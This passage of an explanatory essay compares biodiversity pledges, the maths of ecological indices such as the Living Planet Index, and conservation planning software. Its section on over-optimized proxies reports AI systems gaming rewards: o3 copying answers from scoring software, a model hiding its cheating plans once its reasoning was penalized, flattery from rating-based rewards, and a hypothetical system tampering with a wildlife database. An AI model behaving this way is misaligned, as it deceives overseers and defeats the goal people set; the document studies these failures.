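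If a region has 1,000 hectares of heath and a target of 2,000, the ratio is 2, so a company that destroys 10 hectares has to create 20. If companies destroy 100 hectares, they create 200, and the region ends up with 1,100. Under a rule of 10 per cent net gain, measured by area, they would create 110 and the region would end up with 1,010.

The ratio can also be 1, for a habitat that the government wants to keep at its present level, or lower than 1, for one so widespread that some decline is acceptable. Simmonds and colleagues call this last case managed net loss and expect it to be rare. It makes the government state openly how much it is willing to lose, whereas a baseline of forecast decline hides the same loss in an assumption.

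Under the proposal, the government would still have to provide most of the extra habitat itself. In the heath example, developers contribute only 100 of the 1,000 extra hectares, and with no development they would contribute none. The government would also need a sensible target for every habitat that builders might damage. Choosing those targets is as much a matter of values as choosing 30 per cent, and a ministry under pressure from builders could set them low. Still, the public could then argue about a stated amount of heath, which is easier to understand than discount factors.

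### The meaning of nature positive

*Nature positive* applies the idea of net gain to the whole planet. Harvey Locke, Johan Rockström and a group of conservation and business leaders set it out in *A Nature-Positive World* (2021) as three objectives: zero net loss of nature from 2020, a net positive state by 2030, and full recovery by 2050. Nature Positive Initiative's *Nature Positive Forum description* (2024) traces the definition to that group's campaign, which Locke helped to lead. Twenty-seven organizations launched the Initiative in September 2023 to defend the meaning of the term. The Initiative's *What is Nature Positive* describes nature positive more simply as "more nature in the world in 2030 than in 2020".

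The Framework does not use the phrase "nature positive", although its supporters had wanted governments to adopt it. In the Framework's mission, the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to halt and reverse biodiversity loss by 2030 and "put nature on a path to recovery". This goal is close to nature positive, but it has no baseline year, which affects what counts as success.

Suppose nature stood at 100 in 2020, falls to 90 by 2027 and recovers to 94 by 2030. The loss has stopped and reversed, so governments could reasonably claim to have fulfilled the mission. But there is less nature than in 2020, so the world has failed the Initiative's test. Definitions of nature positive can leave this distinction unclear. The EU Business & Biodiversity Platform's *Thematic Report on Nature Positive* defines the term to mean that nature should be "visibly and measurably on the path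 of recovery" by 2030. A rise from 90 to 94 seems to fit those words, even though the report also equates them with "net positive".

Nature positive is more demanding than a gain against a forecast because it is measured from a baseline year. Researchers at the University of Oxford argue that any definition should require biodiversity to recover in absolute terms, rather than just decline less than forecast. By that definition, a company that only slowed the loss of a forest, as Ambatovy did, could not count this towards nature positive.

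### Measuring more nature

Gains in nature have no natural unit, because species and habitats in one place can't always replace those lost in another. A hectare of new forest in Norway, for example, can't replace a frog species found only in one Brazilian valley. This limits the comparison campaigners often make between nature positive and net zero, the climate goal of removing as much greenhouse gas as people emit. Carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate wherever people emit it, so removing a tonne in Norway can cancel a tonne emitted in Brazil.

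The Initiative therefore proposed several measures instead of one. The draft metrics it released in early 2025 for companies to test had core measures on land that covered ecosystem extent, ecosystem condition, the intactness of the surrounding landscape, and species extinction risk. Separate measures make it harder to hide a loss in one place behind a gain in another, but they also make it less clear when anyone has succeeded. If a company's land gains forest but a rare orchid there moves closer to extinction, someone has to decide whether the result is positive overall or whether every measure must improve.

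Much of a company's effect on nature also happens on land it doesn't own. A supermarket may plant wildflowers around its car parks and sell beef from newly cleared pasture on another continent. To know whether its overall effect is positive, the supermarket would have to trace thousands of products to particular farms and find out what lived there in 2020.

### What companies have promised

Prue Addison and colleagues (2019) read the sustainability reports of the world's 100 largest companies by revenue and found few promises that anyone could check. Forty-nine companies mentioned biodiversity and 31 made a clear commitment, but only five commitments were specific, measurable and tied to a date. Nine companies gave figures for what they had done, such as the area of habitat they had restored, but none reported a measured result for biodiversity.

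Those reports date from before the phrase nature positive became popular, so company practice may have improved since. In 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their social and environmental record, reviewed almost 400 of them and found that only about 5 per cent had scientifically assessed how their operations affected nature. Without such an assessment, a company can't know whether its effect is positive.

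A voluntary promise is also easy to withdraw. In 2004 the mining company Rio Tinto promised a net positive impact on biodiversity, and conservationists held it up as a leader. It dropped the company-wide goal around 2016, and no regulator could hold it to the pledge. English builders have a far more modest goal, but it is a legal obligation, and a builder who fails to submit a net gain plan can't lawfully start work.

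### The charge of dilution

E. J. Milner-Gulland, a conservation scientist at Oxford, warned in *Don't dilute the term Nature Positive* (2022) that people were using the phrase for almost any action that benefits nature. Paying for a community orchard is good, but if a bank calls itself nature positive because it did so, readers will assume that its gains for nature outweigh the damage from everything it finances.

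Maron and colleagues (2024) identified a related risk that companies would use nature positive to bypass the mitigation hierarchy. A mining company that had destroyed a wetland could fund a popular tree-planting scheme and present the two together as a contribution to global recovery, even though the scheme did nothing for the wetland's birds. Maron and colleagues argued that companies must first avoid, reduce and compensate for their own damage, replacing what was lost with something similar, and that only action beyond this should count as a contribution.

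The Initiative's main answer is that nature positive is a goal for society, which a company can contribute to but can't achieve alone. This rules out the most misleading claim, that a bank is itself nature positive. The Initiative also hopes that common metrics will let outsiders check what companies report.

This answer prevents false claims better than it prevents small efforts. "Contribute" implies no minimum, so a company that plants one hedge can use the word as truthfully as one that redesigns its supply chain. Nature could keep declining, and the global goal could fail, even if every company did what it claimed. National pledges towards 30x30 have the same weakness. The requirement that Maron and colleagues propose would help, because it sets a minimum for each company based on its own damage.

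### Where each pledge stops

| Pledge | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No net loss | a minimum equal to the baseline | the choice of baseline and the amount of nature that people may trade |
| England's net gain | at least 110 per cent of the present units for each project covered | total habitat destroyed, exempt sites and what happens after 30 years |
| Compensation tied to a target | a final amount for each habitat or species | who sets the target and who supplies the rest |
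| Nature positive by 2030 | a direction, upwards from 2020 | how far, and for which parts of nature |
| Full recovery by 2050 | an end point | the state that counts as recovered |

England's rule sets a bounded goal for the builder, who has finished once the 17.6 units are in place and maintained. It doesn't limit the total area that builders can develop. They could destroy and replace a tenth of the country's grassland, or half of it, and still comply as long as each project delivers its 10 per cent gain. Planning law and the protection of irreplaceable habitats limit the total.

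"Positive" specifies little more than a direction. If an index of nature stood at 100 in 2020, either 100.1 or 130 in 2030 would be positive. A government that wanted to do the minimum could stop at 100.1, and the word sets no upper limit for one that wanted to do as much as possible.

Full recovery has an end point, but it depends on which past state people want to return to. Woodland covered most of England before farming began and covers about a tenth of it now. If full recovery meant the state before farming, the country would have to give up most of its fields, much as plan C removed the farms on the island. If it meant the state in 1970, far less would have to change. The Initiative's short definition doesn't name a reference state, so although full recovery sounds like the most definite pledge, it doesn't specify how much nature must be restored.

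Net gain also shows what can go wrong when someone maximizes a quantity designed as a minimum. Under England's rule, builders who destroy 100 units must deliver 110, a gain of 10, and those who destroy 1,000 must deliver 1,100, a gain of 100. So an official or planning program told to maximize the total net gain from development would approve as many damaging projects as possible. A builder who only has to reach 110 per cent has no reason to damage more land than is needed for the houses.

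## What happens when an ecological index is maximized

An ecological index measures the state of nature itself, so maximizing it doesn't reward development the way maximizing net gain does. But researchers decide what to count and how to average it, and a system that maximizes the index will act on those decisions even where the results are absurd.

### How three indices work

The *Living Planet Index* tracks the average change in the size of monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. The Zoological Society of London manages it with WWF. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, set out the steps from the published computer code. For each population, researchers compare the number of animals, *N*, in one year with the number in the next:

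λ = log₁₀(N next year / N this year)

A population that doubles has a λ of about 0.3 and one that halves has a λ of about −0.3, so the two cancel out. Researchers average λ over the populations of each species, then over species, over groups such as birds, over regions of the world, and finally over land, fresh water and sea. Groups and regions with more species get more weight, while land, fresh water and sea get equal weight. The index starts at 1 in 1970, and each year researchers multiply it by 10 to the power of the average λ. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* ratios.

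WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the average decline in wildlife populations between 1970 and 2022 at 73 per cent. Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) gives declines of 85 per cent for fresh water, 69 for land and 59 for the sea. The fractions of the 1970 level that remain are therefore 0.15, 0.31 and 0.41. The cube root of their product is 0.27, which matches the overall decline of 73 per cent.

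The *Red List Index* measures extinction risk, as *Spatially Explicit Trends in the Global Conservation Status of Vertebrates* explains. Experts working with IUCN place each species in a category, which scores 0 for "least concern", 1 for near threatened, 2 for vulnerable, 3 for endangered, 4 for critically endangered and 5 for extinct. The formula is:

Red List Index = 1 − (sum of scores) / (5 × number of species)

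If nine species out of ten are of least concern and one is critically endangered, the index is 1 − 4/50, or 0.92.

The *Biodiversity Intactness Index* estimates how much of a region's original biodiversity remains. Robert Scholes and Reinette Biggs proposed it in 2005 with this formula:

Biodiversity Intactness Index = Σ(R × A × I) / Σ(R × A)

The sums run over every combination of species group, ecosystem and land use. *R* is the number of species, *A* is the area, and *I* is the average population size of those species as a share of the undisturbed level. Suppose half a region is wild, with populations at 100 per cent of the undisturbed level, and the other half is farmland, with populations at 40 per cent. If both halves originally had the same number of species, the index is 70 per cent.

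### Ten populations

A small version of the Living Planet Index shows how a maximizer could raise the index by increasing a single tiny population. Suppose the index covers ten populations with equal weight, and nine of them hold steady. If the tenth falls by 99 per cent, to 0.01 of its starting size, the index drops by 37 per cent, because the tenth root of 0.01 is 0.63. If it instead grows from 1 animal to 100, the index rises by 58 per cent, because the tenth root of 100 is 1.58.

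| Change | Animals gained or lost | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| One population falls from 10,000 to 100 | −9,900 | −37 per cent |
| One population grows from 1 to 100 | +99 | +58 per cent |
| One population grows from 10,000 to 20,000 | +10,000 | +7 per cent |
| The first two changes together | −9,801 | none |

A system that maximized this index would therefore breed rare species that are cheap to multiply. A frog that lays thousands of eggs in a tank would be a much better investment than a whale that has one calf every few years. Conservationists also prioritize rare animals, but they would turn to the whale once the frog was secure. The system would keep releasing frogs for as long as doubling their number cost less than doubling any other population.

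In the last row of the table, almost 10,000 animals are gone, but the index is unchanged. This shows why *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance* (Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho, 2022) argues against reading the index as a count of animals.

There are still good reasons to use a geometric mean. In a simple total, an increase in anchovies could hide the loss of every tiger. In the simulated communities of *Linking Indices for Biodiversity Monitoring to Extinction Risk Theory*, indices based on a geometric mean tracked the share of species going extinct better than those based on an ordinary average. McRae, Cornford and colleagues (2025), several of whom help to produce the Living Planet Index, add in *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* that populations shrink before species die out, so the index can give an early warning. This is a strong defence of the index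 as a measurement, but an accurate index can still be easy to manipulate.

### How much a few populations matter

The real index covers far more than ten populations, which should make it harder to move. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, counts 35,803 populations in the latest edition, of which 50 per cent were declining, 43 per cent increasing and 7 per cent stable. Despite this near balance, the average fall was 73 per cent because some declines were extremely steep.

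Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, tested how much those extremes mattered in an earlier version of the data. When they removed the 2.4 per cent of populations that had declined most, about 350 of 14,700, a global decline of more than 50 per cent became a slight increase. Removing the same share of the fastest-growing populations deepened the decline to 71 per cent.

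Their study also includes an example that exaggerates the problem. They write that if one population fell by 99 per cent and another grew fifty-fold, the geometric mean would show a 50 per cent decline. The decline would actually be 29 per cent, because the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two ratios, and the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71.

*Do not downplay biodiversity loss* (Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues, 2022) replied that the main analysis had removed steep declines but kept steep increases, and that the decline reappears if both are removed. It also cited independent evidence, including a 29 per cent fall in North American bird numbers over 48 years. Leung and colleagues answered that longer records, which should be more reliable, show less decline than short ones.

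Toszogyova and colleagues found that choices in the calculation matter too. In one version of the data, a single declining population of vipers represented all reptiles and amphibians in Europe and northern Asia from 1974 to 1977. The land index for the whole region ended 17 per cent below its starting level with those four records and 72 per cent above it without them. The calculation also uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers add a small amount to every number in a series that contains a zero. When Toszogyova and colleagues left the zeros out instead, the global decline shrank from 67 to 48 per cent.

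The managers of the index have since removed the viper population. In their *Reply to* the managers' response, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova accept this but argue that other small groups of records have similar influence. They also argue that the main choices behind the index all make the decline look steeper. One of these choices is to give extra weight to species-rich regions. In *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017) estimated a decline of 58 per cent with this weighting and 20 per cent without it. The weighting has a sound purpose, because researchers have monitored tropical wildlife much less than European wildlife. But *Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* explains that it can put the most weight where there are the fewest data.

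None of this shows that wildlife is doing well. The critics say the true decline could be smaller or larger than the corrected figures, since nobody counted many of the populations that vanished under plantations. If the index is to be maximized, how easily it can be changed matters more than whether it overstates or understates the decline. A system would raise the index most by spending its budget where one monitored population represents a whole group and ignoring populations that nobody monitors.

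A system with access to the database could also raise today's figure without affecting any animals, by searching archives for populations that grew in the 1970s and adding them. Ritchie explains that the whole trend line shifts between editions as researchers add records, so the change from a 69 per cent decline in the 2022 edition to 73 per cent in the 2024 edition mostly reflects different data.

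A target on the same index has some of the same faults. England has a legal target to raise the abundance of its species by 10 per cent, which officials will assess with a similar index. McRae and colleagues note that England could meet it through small recoveries in many species or large ones in a few. If a tenth of the species grew to 2.6 times their present numbers and the rest stayed the same, an equally weighted index would rise by 10 per cent. The government could at least stop once it had done this, while a maximizer would go on to the next species whose numbers it could raise cheaply.

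### A scale with a top

The Living Planet Index has no maximum, although food and space limit how many animals can live in the wild. The Red List Index has a maximum of 1, reached when every species is classed as Least Concern. The Biodiversity Intactness Index has a maximum of 100 per cent, reached when the original wildlife is back at its undisturbed level.

Maximizing a capped index differs from pursuing a bounded goal, even though a system could in principle finish, because the top of the scale is a state of perfection rather than a level that people have chosen as enough. The region that is half wild and half farmed has an intactness of 70 per cent. If restored farmland recovers fully, people who wanted 75 per cent would return a sixth of the farmland to nature. If they wanted 90 per cent, a provisional limit in the 2015 revision of the planetary boundaries, they would return two-thirds.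 A maximizer would return all of it, which is plan C from the island example, and then begin restoring the land occupied by roads and villages.

The Red List Index has a less drastic maximum, because many species can be safe in a landscape with farms in it, but reaching it would still be very hard. A fish that lives in a single spring may count as vulnerable however well people look after the spring, since one accident could wipe it out. A maximizer could raise the index by releasing the fish into other springs, even if it ate what lived there, as long as the fish's improved category raised the index more than the harm to other species lowered it.

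The categories are also broad enough to hide losses. A common, short-lived bird that declines by 10 per cent every decade can remain in the Least Concern category, even though its population will have fallen by about 41 per cent after 50 years. A system designed only to raise the Red List Index would have no reason to prevent this decline until the species approached the next category.

### What the objective omits

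These formulas, even if corrected, would still leave out most of what people value about land. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled this kind of omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value *L* attributes of the world, but the system's objective covers only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). More of any attribute is better for people, and more of any covered attribute raises the objective. Because resources are limited, the system can eventually gain more of one attribute only by giving up some of another.

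Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could take resources from an attribute still above its minimum and raise the objective further, so the state would not be final.

The island of 100 square kilometres illustrates this. Suppose people value both wild land and farmland, and each extra square kilometre of either is worth less to them than the last. A simple way to write their total benefit is √(wild land) + √(farmland). The system's objective includes only wild land.

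| Wild land (km²) | Farmland (km²) | Benefit to people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The first 40 square kilometres of extra wild land make people better off, so the objective would look like a good one at first. Beyond 50, further additions harm people more than they help, and beyond 90 people are worse off than at the start, even though the objective has risen at every step.

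In this example the damage is limited, because people still get some benefit from an island with no farms. The second theorem shows that for any level of benefit, however low, maximization will leave people below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that gains in what the objective covers can't make up for ever larger losses in what it omits. This is true if, for example, each extra gain is worth less than the last.

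These conditions don't always hold in conservation. A forest that shelters more birds may also store carbon and keep a river clean, so a system that restored it for the birds alone would improve the other two as well. Laws can also limit how much is lost. If courts reliably prevent evictions, a system that obeys them can't eliminate people's security in their homes.

The theorem is most worrying for things that compete with wildlife and have weak protection. The Living Planet Index covers neither insects nor plants, so a system could raise it by replacing a flower-rich meadow with a fish pond. Since 2024 the index has covered only native species, so if a system poisoned every feral cat on an island, the index would count the gain for the birds but not the cats' suffering.

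People's claims on land fit the theorem's conditions even better. None of the three indices includes these claims, they compete directly with habitat, and those based on custom often have little legal force. A system that maximized the Biodiversity Intactness Index would have reason to carry out evictions like that of the Ogiek in Kenya wherever it could, because people's use of land usually lowers the index.

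### Over-optimized proxies in AI training

Nobody has yet given a capable AI system control of real land and told it to maximize an ecological index, so the experimental evidence comes from other tasks. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it for its score instead of for finishing the race. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. A system maximizing an ecological index could similarly raise its score by keeping frogs in a tank instead of restoring their habitat.

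In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how such failures develop. They used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its verdicts. They then selected a chatbot's answers by the smaller models' scores. The large model's score for the answers, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When they drew many answers and kept the best, this formula fitted the results:

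true score = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β, so it rises and falls as it did on the island. With a better proxy, the true score reached a higher peak.

Maximizing a proxy often lowers true performance, but not always. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues (2023) ran thousands of experiments in small simulated worlds and found that true performance dropped in about a fifth of them. A proxy that is close enough to the real goal can be maximized without this drop, at least in a simple world.

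More recently, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People tend to like helpful answers, so the ratings were a reasonable proxy for helpfulness until OpenAI trained the model to improve them.

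In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 found the correct answer in the scoring software and returned it without doing the work. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. A modern model might therefore tamper with the wildlife database even if it understood what conservationists meant.

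*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that greater capability makes the problem worse, because a more powerful planner can exploit a small ambiguity in its instructions more fully. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and chatbots and coding tests are very different from land management. But the index has both weaknesses found in these cases, because a system could raise it by distorting the real world or by altering the measurement directly.

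### Proposals to give AI ecological aims

In *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe* (2022), Seth Baum and Andrea Owe argue that AI ethics wrongly excludes the moral significance of nonhumans. They call for AI to serve more than human interests and discuss what this would mean for moral philosophy and computer science. Their argument supports including nature among an AI system's goals, but it doesn't require reducing nature to one number.

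Marcin Korecki goes further in *Biospheric AI* (2024), arguing that neither human values nor the interests of all sentient creatures capture the complexity of the biosphere. He proposes building AI from an ecocentric perspective, in which ecosystems matter in themselves. He presents his designs as hypothetical and his paper as the first step in a research programme.

Anyone who built such a system would still have to state its aim in a form that a machine could pursue. If they chose one of the three indices, the system would have that index's faults, and an ecocentric designer would have as much reason as a farmer to object to a world full of tank-bred frogs. The theorem also applies to an objective that covers only human benefits, because such an objective omits wildlife. Baum, Owe and Korecki are therefore right that leaving nature out is dangerous too.

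### Better indices, or several at once

The best defence of maximizing is that these faults belong to particular indices and can be fixed. Researchers could add insects and plants, survey more of the tropics and limit how much any one population can contribute. Gao and colleagues' results partly support this, since better proxies allowed more optimization before quality fell.

Capping yearly growth rates would only slow the problem down. A system could no longer get full credit for turning 1 frog into 100 in one season, but it could spread the increase over several years. Storch and colleagues object to such caps because they replace real growth rates with artificial ones. Even a perfect index of wildlife would omit farmers. If designers added human welfare, culture and everything else that matters, they would no longer have an ecological index, and they would have to decide how much farmland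 a given amount of wildlife is worth.

Using several indices together looks more promising, since a tank of frogs might raise the Living Planet Index but would do little for intactness. WWF finds that the three indices and records of extinctions all point in the same direction, which is good evidence that nature is in trouble. But nobody is maximizing any of these measures now, and they may stop agreeing if someone does. Similarly, marks in French and mathematics may rise and fall together across a school, but a pupil who wants only a higher average will work on whichever subject is easier to improve.

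The method of combining the indices matters too. Suppose plan X improves one index by 10 points and another by 0, plan Y does the reverse, and plan Z improves both by 4. If a system ranks plans by a weighted average of the two improvements, it will never choose Z, the balanced plan. Whatever the weights, Z scores 4 and the better of X and Y scores at least 5. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe this limit of weighted sums and argue for systems that keep their objectives separate. Such a system could compare plans by their smaller improvement and choose Z.

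Adding measures also gives a system more to game. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to pass by making its programs quit before the tests ran. When they also penalized it for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, it often kept cheating without writing the plans down.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a different remedy, which is for people to revise the objective as they see its effects. On the island, they could add farmland to the objective once wild land passed 50 square kilometres. This works only if they notice in time and the system lets them make the change, and no revision will bring back an insect that went extinct while nobody was monitoring it.

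Another way to combine indices is to set a minimum for each, so that a plan can't trade away farmland or insects for more birds. That would answer much of the objection to a single index, but somebody would have to choose the minimums. Alternatively, designers could limit how hard the system optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss such limits as a way to reduce the risk from a badly specified objective.

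## Targets against maximization in conservation planning

Conservation planners have been choosing between targets and maximization for decades, because they have to set one or the other as the objective in their planning software. They divide a region into sites, often squares on a grid, and record the cost of protecting each site and how much of each species' range it contains. Some regions have almost a million squares, so nobody could compare the possible plans by hand.

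The software selects sites that complement each other. Suppose one wood has ten species of bird, a second wood has nine of the same ten, and a bog has two species found in neither wood. A planner who wants to cover every species with two sites should choose the first wood and the bog, even though the second wood has more species than the bog. *Advances in systematic conservation planning to meet global biodiversity goals*, by Giakoumi, Richardson and colleagues, describes complementarity as the basis of all systematic conservation plans.

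### Two ways to state the problem

In the *minimum-set problem*, the planner sets a target for every species and looks for the cheapest set of sites that meets all of them:

minimize Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ subject to Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ tⱼ for every species *j*

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the planner selects site *i* and 0 otherwise, *cᵢ* is the site's cost, *rᵢⱼ* is the share of species *j*'s range that lies in the site, and *tⱼ* is the target for that species, such as 30 per cent.

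The most widely used program for this problem is Marxan, which Ian Ball and Hugh Possingham developed at the University of Queensland. Marxan treats a missed target as a heavy cost instead of forbidding it. *Integrated conservation of linear heritage landscapes from a biocultural diversity perspective*, which applies Marxan to an ancient trail in China, gives the score that the program tries to minimize. In words, it is:

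score = cost of sites + penalties for missed targets + weight × length of boundary

The last term favours compact reserves over scattered fragments. Marxan searches by trial and error, so it usually finds a plan close to the cheapest. A newer program, prioritizr, can use exact methods that are guaranteed to find the cheapest plan.

In *benefit maximization*, the planner fixes the budget and tries to get as much as possible for it:

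maximize Σⱼ wⱼ f(Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ) subject to Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B

*B* is the budget, in money or land, and *wⱼ* is the importance of species *j*. The function *f* converts the protected share of a species' range into a benefit.

Carwardine and colleagues compare five shapes for *f*. Two contain a target. In one, the benefit jumps from zero to its maximum when protection reaches the target. In the other, it rises steadily up to the target and then stays level. These match the two kinds of floor in the island example. In the remaining three shapes, the benefit keeps rising until the whole range is protected. One is a straight line, one flattens gradually because the first tenth of a species' range matters more than the last, and one is S-shaped, for species that need a lot of habitat before they benefit much.

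Zonation, developed by Atte Moilanen and colleagues, takes the second approach without solving the formula exactly. It starts with the whole region protected and repeatedly removes the site whose loss would matter least until none are left. The order of removal ranks every site, and a government that can afford to protect 10 per cent of the region protects the top tenth of the ranking.

### Three species and four sites

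Suppose three species live in four sites of equal size, and each site costs $1 million to protect. The table shows how much of each species' range lies in each site.

| Site | Frog | Orchid | Lizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 per cent | 30 per cent | 5 per cent |
| B | 25 per cent | 60 per cent | 5 per cent |
| C | 15 per cent | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |
| D | 0 per cent | 5 per cent | 70 per cent |

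A planner with a target of 30 per cent for each species chooses A and D, the only pair that meets all three targets. A planner who has $2 million and maximizes average coverage chooses A and B.

| Plan | Frog | Orchid | Lizard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 60 per cent | 35 per cent | 75 per cent | 57 per cent |
| A and B | 85 per cent | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 62 per cent |

Maximizing raises the average by 5 percentage points but protects only a tenth of the lizard's range. Site D holds most of the lizards and little else, so it adds less to the average than site B.

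This result depends on *f* being a straight line. If the benefit is the square root of the protected share, a species' first few per cent count for much more than its last few, and the maximizer chooses A and D as well. A well-chosen curve can protect the lizard without a target, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum, because the maximizer would still leave out site D if it were expensive enough.

The planner with targets has a different weakness. Suppose the target is 25 per cent, and site C costs $10,000 less than the others. Four pairs now meet the targets. The two that include C are the cheapest, and their average coverage is 45 and 43 per cent. By choosing either one, the planner saves $10,000 out of $2 million but gives up at least 11 percentage points of average coverage compared with A and D.

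This planner would also leave a third million unspent, since the targets are already met. A planner who met the targets first and then maximized with the remaining money would add site B to A and D and raise the average to 87 per cent.

### The test on real species

*Evaluating trade-offs between species targets and average coverage in spatial conservation planning* (Cavalcante, Kujala and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice between targets and average coverage matters. It used five published datasets covering 6,434 species in total, including the butterflies of Borneo and the world's land mammals.

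For each dataset, they used prioritizr to solve the minimum-set problem with a target of 10 per cent of every species' range. They then ran Zonation on the same data, with no targets and equal weight for every species, and took its top-ranked sites up to the same total area. They repeated the comparison with targets of 20 and 30 per cent.

In a fourth version, they scaled the targets to each species' range, from 95 per cent for the smallest range in a dataset to 20 per cent for the largest. More demanding versions were impractical because prioritizr selected every site in some datasets, which left nothing to compare.

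The table gives the average share of a species' range that each plan covered, in per cent, with Zonation first and prioritizr second.

| Dataset | Species | 10 per cent target | 20 per cent target | 30 per cent target | Scaled targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European trees | 67 | 16 and 12 | 30 and 23 | 43 and 34 | 53 and 48 |
| Borneo butterflies | 77 | 14 and 11 | 27 and 22 | 38 and 33 | 90 and 86 |
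| Northern forest birds | 96 | 18 and 11 | 34 and 21 | 48 and 32 | 71 and 52 |
| Deep-water corals | 586 | 51 and 22 | 75 and 40 | 88 and 52 | 93 and 70 |
| Land mammals | 5,608 | 50 and 20 | 68 and 30 | 80 and 40 | 90 and 70 |

Zonation achieved higher average coverage in all 20 comparisons. Across all species and targets, it averaged 71 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for prioritizr. However, 87 per cent of the species were mammals, so these averages mostly reflect one dataset. Weighting each dataset equally gives averages of about 54 and 36 per cent, which makes Zonation's coverage about 1.5 times prioritizr's instead of nearly double. For the butterflies, Zonation's advantage was never more than 5 percentage points.

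Only prioritizr guaranteed minimum coverage, and every species met its target in all of its runs. Coverage varied much more between species under Zonation. In the first mammal comparison, its average was 50 per cent, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far species typically were from that average) of 34 percentage points.

The two results have much the same cause. Once a species has reached its target, protecting more of it has no value in the minimum-set formula, so many species end up just above their targets. The forest birds averaged 11, 21 and 32 per cent under the three flat targets. Zonation can leave a species with little protection if covering it would take a lot of land, and use that land instead for many species that are easier to cover.

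Species with small ranges are often easier to protect, because all the habitat of a mouse that lives in one valley may cover less land than 1 per cent of a wolf's range. Cavalcante and colleagues found that Zonation tended to give narrow-range species more coverage than prioritizr did. This partly answers the fear that maximizing will leave rare species unprotected, although it can still happen to one in an inconvenient place, like the lizard.

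Average coverage is itself a proxy for survival. Raising the protected share of a common bird's range from 40 to 90 per cent may make no difference to its survival, while raising an endangered lizard's from 5 to 30 per cent may save it. Each program did best on the measure closest to what it optimizes, which is a reason to report both. But Cavalcante and colleagues did not estimate how many species would survive under either plan, so their results don't settle which is better for wildlife.

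Moilanen, who developed Zonation, is one of the six authors. He and three of the others also wrote the paper that introduced the version they tested. They declared no competing interests and published example data and code. They also used an exact solver for the rival approach, so there is little sign that they put it at a disadvantage. However, average coverage is a measure that favors Zonation.

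An earlier comparison favoured Marxan. Delavenne, Metcalfe and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic conservation planning in the eastern English Channel*, used Marxan and Zonation to plan marine reserves with targets of 10, 30 and 50 per cent and three measures of cost. In this study, they set Zonation to meet the targets too. Marxan needed less area in eight of the nine cases, but Zonation's reserves were better connected.

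The two studies are compatible because Marxan is better at meeting targets with little area, while Zonation is better at achieving high average coverage within a given area. Delavenne and colleagues also found that the two programs chose broadly similar places, and that the choice of cost measure affected the plan more than the choice of software did.

### Too many targets, or the wrong ones

Long before the 2025 test, Laitila and Moilanen (2012) argued in *Use of many low-level conservation targets reduces high-level conservation performance* that setting targets for many separate species or habitats can greatly reduce what conservation money achieves overall. Each target rules out some plans, so adding one can't raise the highest achievable total benefit and may lower it. In the four-site example, requiring 30 per cent for the lizard lowers average coverage by 5 points. With thousands of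 species, a few whose targets are hard to meet could determine much of the plan.

That loss may be worth accepting if the targets represent what each species needs, but planners often set them much more crudely. *Strengths and complementarity of systematic conservation planning and Key Biodiversity Area approaches* (Plumptre, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 200 plans made with Marxan or a similar method. In 34 per cent of them, planners used the same percentage for everything. In another 43 per cent, they used one percentage for each broad group, such as threatened species. Only 4 per cent used a formula to vary the target between species, for example by giving higher targets to those with smaller ranges.

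A uniform percentage target favours common species. A 30 per cent target requires protecting 30,000 square kilometres for a deer that lives across 100,000 square kilometres, but only 30 for a beetle with a range of 100, which may be too little for the beetle to survive. The deer's target therefore accounts for most of the land in the plan, although the deer was probably safe anyway.

Carwardine and colleagues attribute most complaints about targets to misuse and poor communication. Planners can give the beetle a higher target than the deer, and should check the software's choices against local knowledge. They also accept that protecting more of a species' range still helps it after its target is met. Targets give this extra protection no value, a simplification that helps spread effort across many species.

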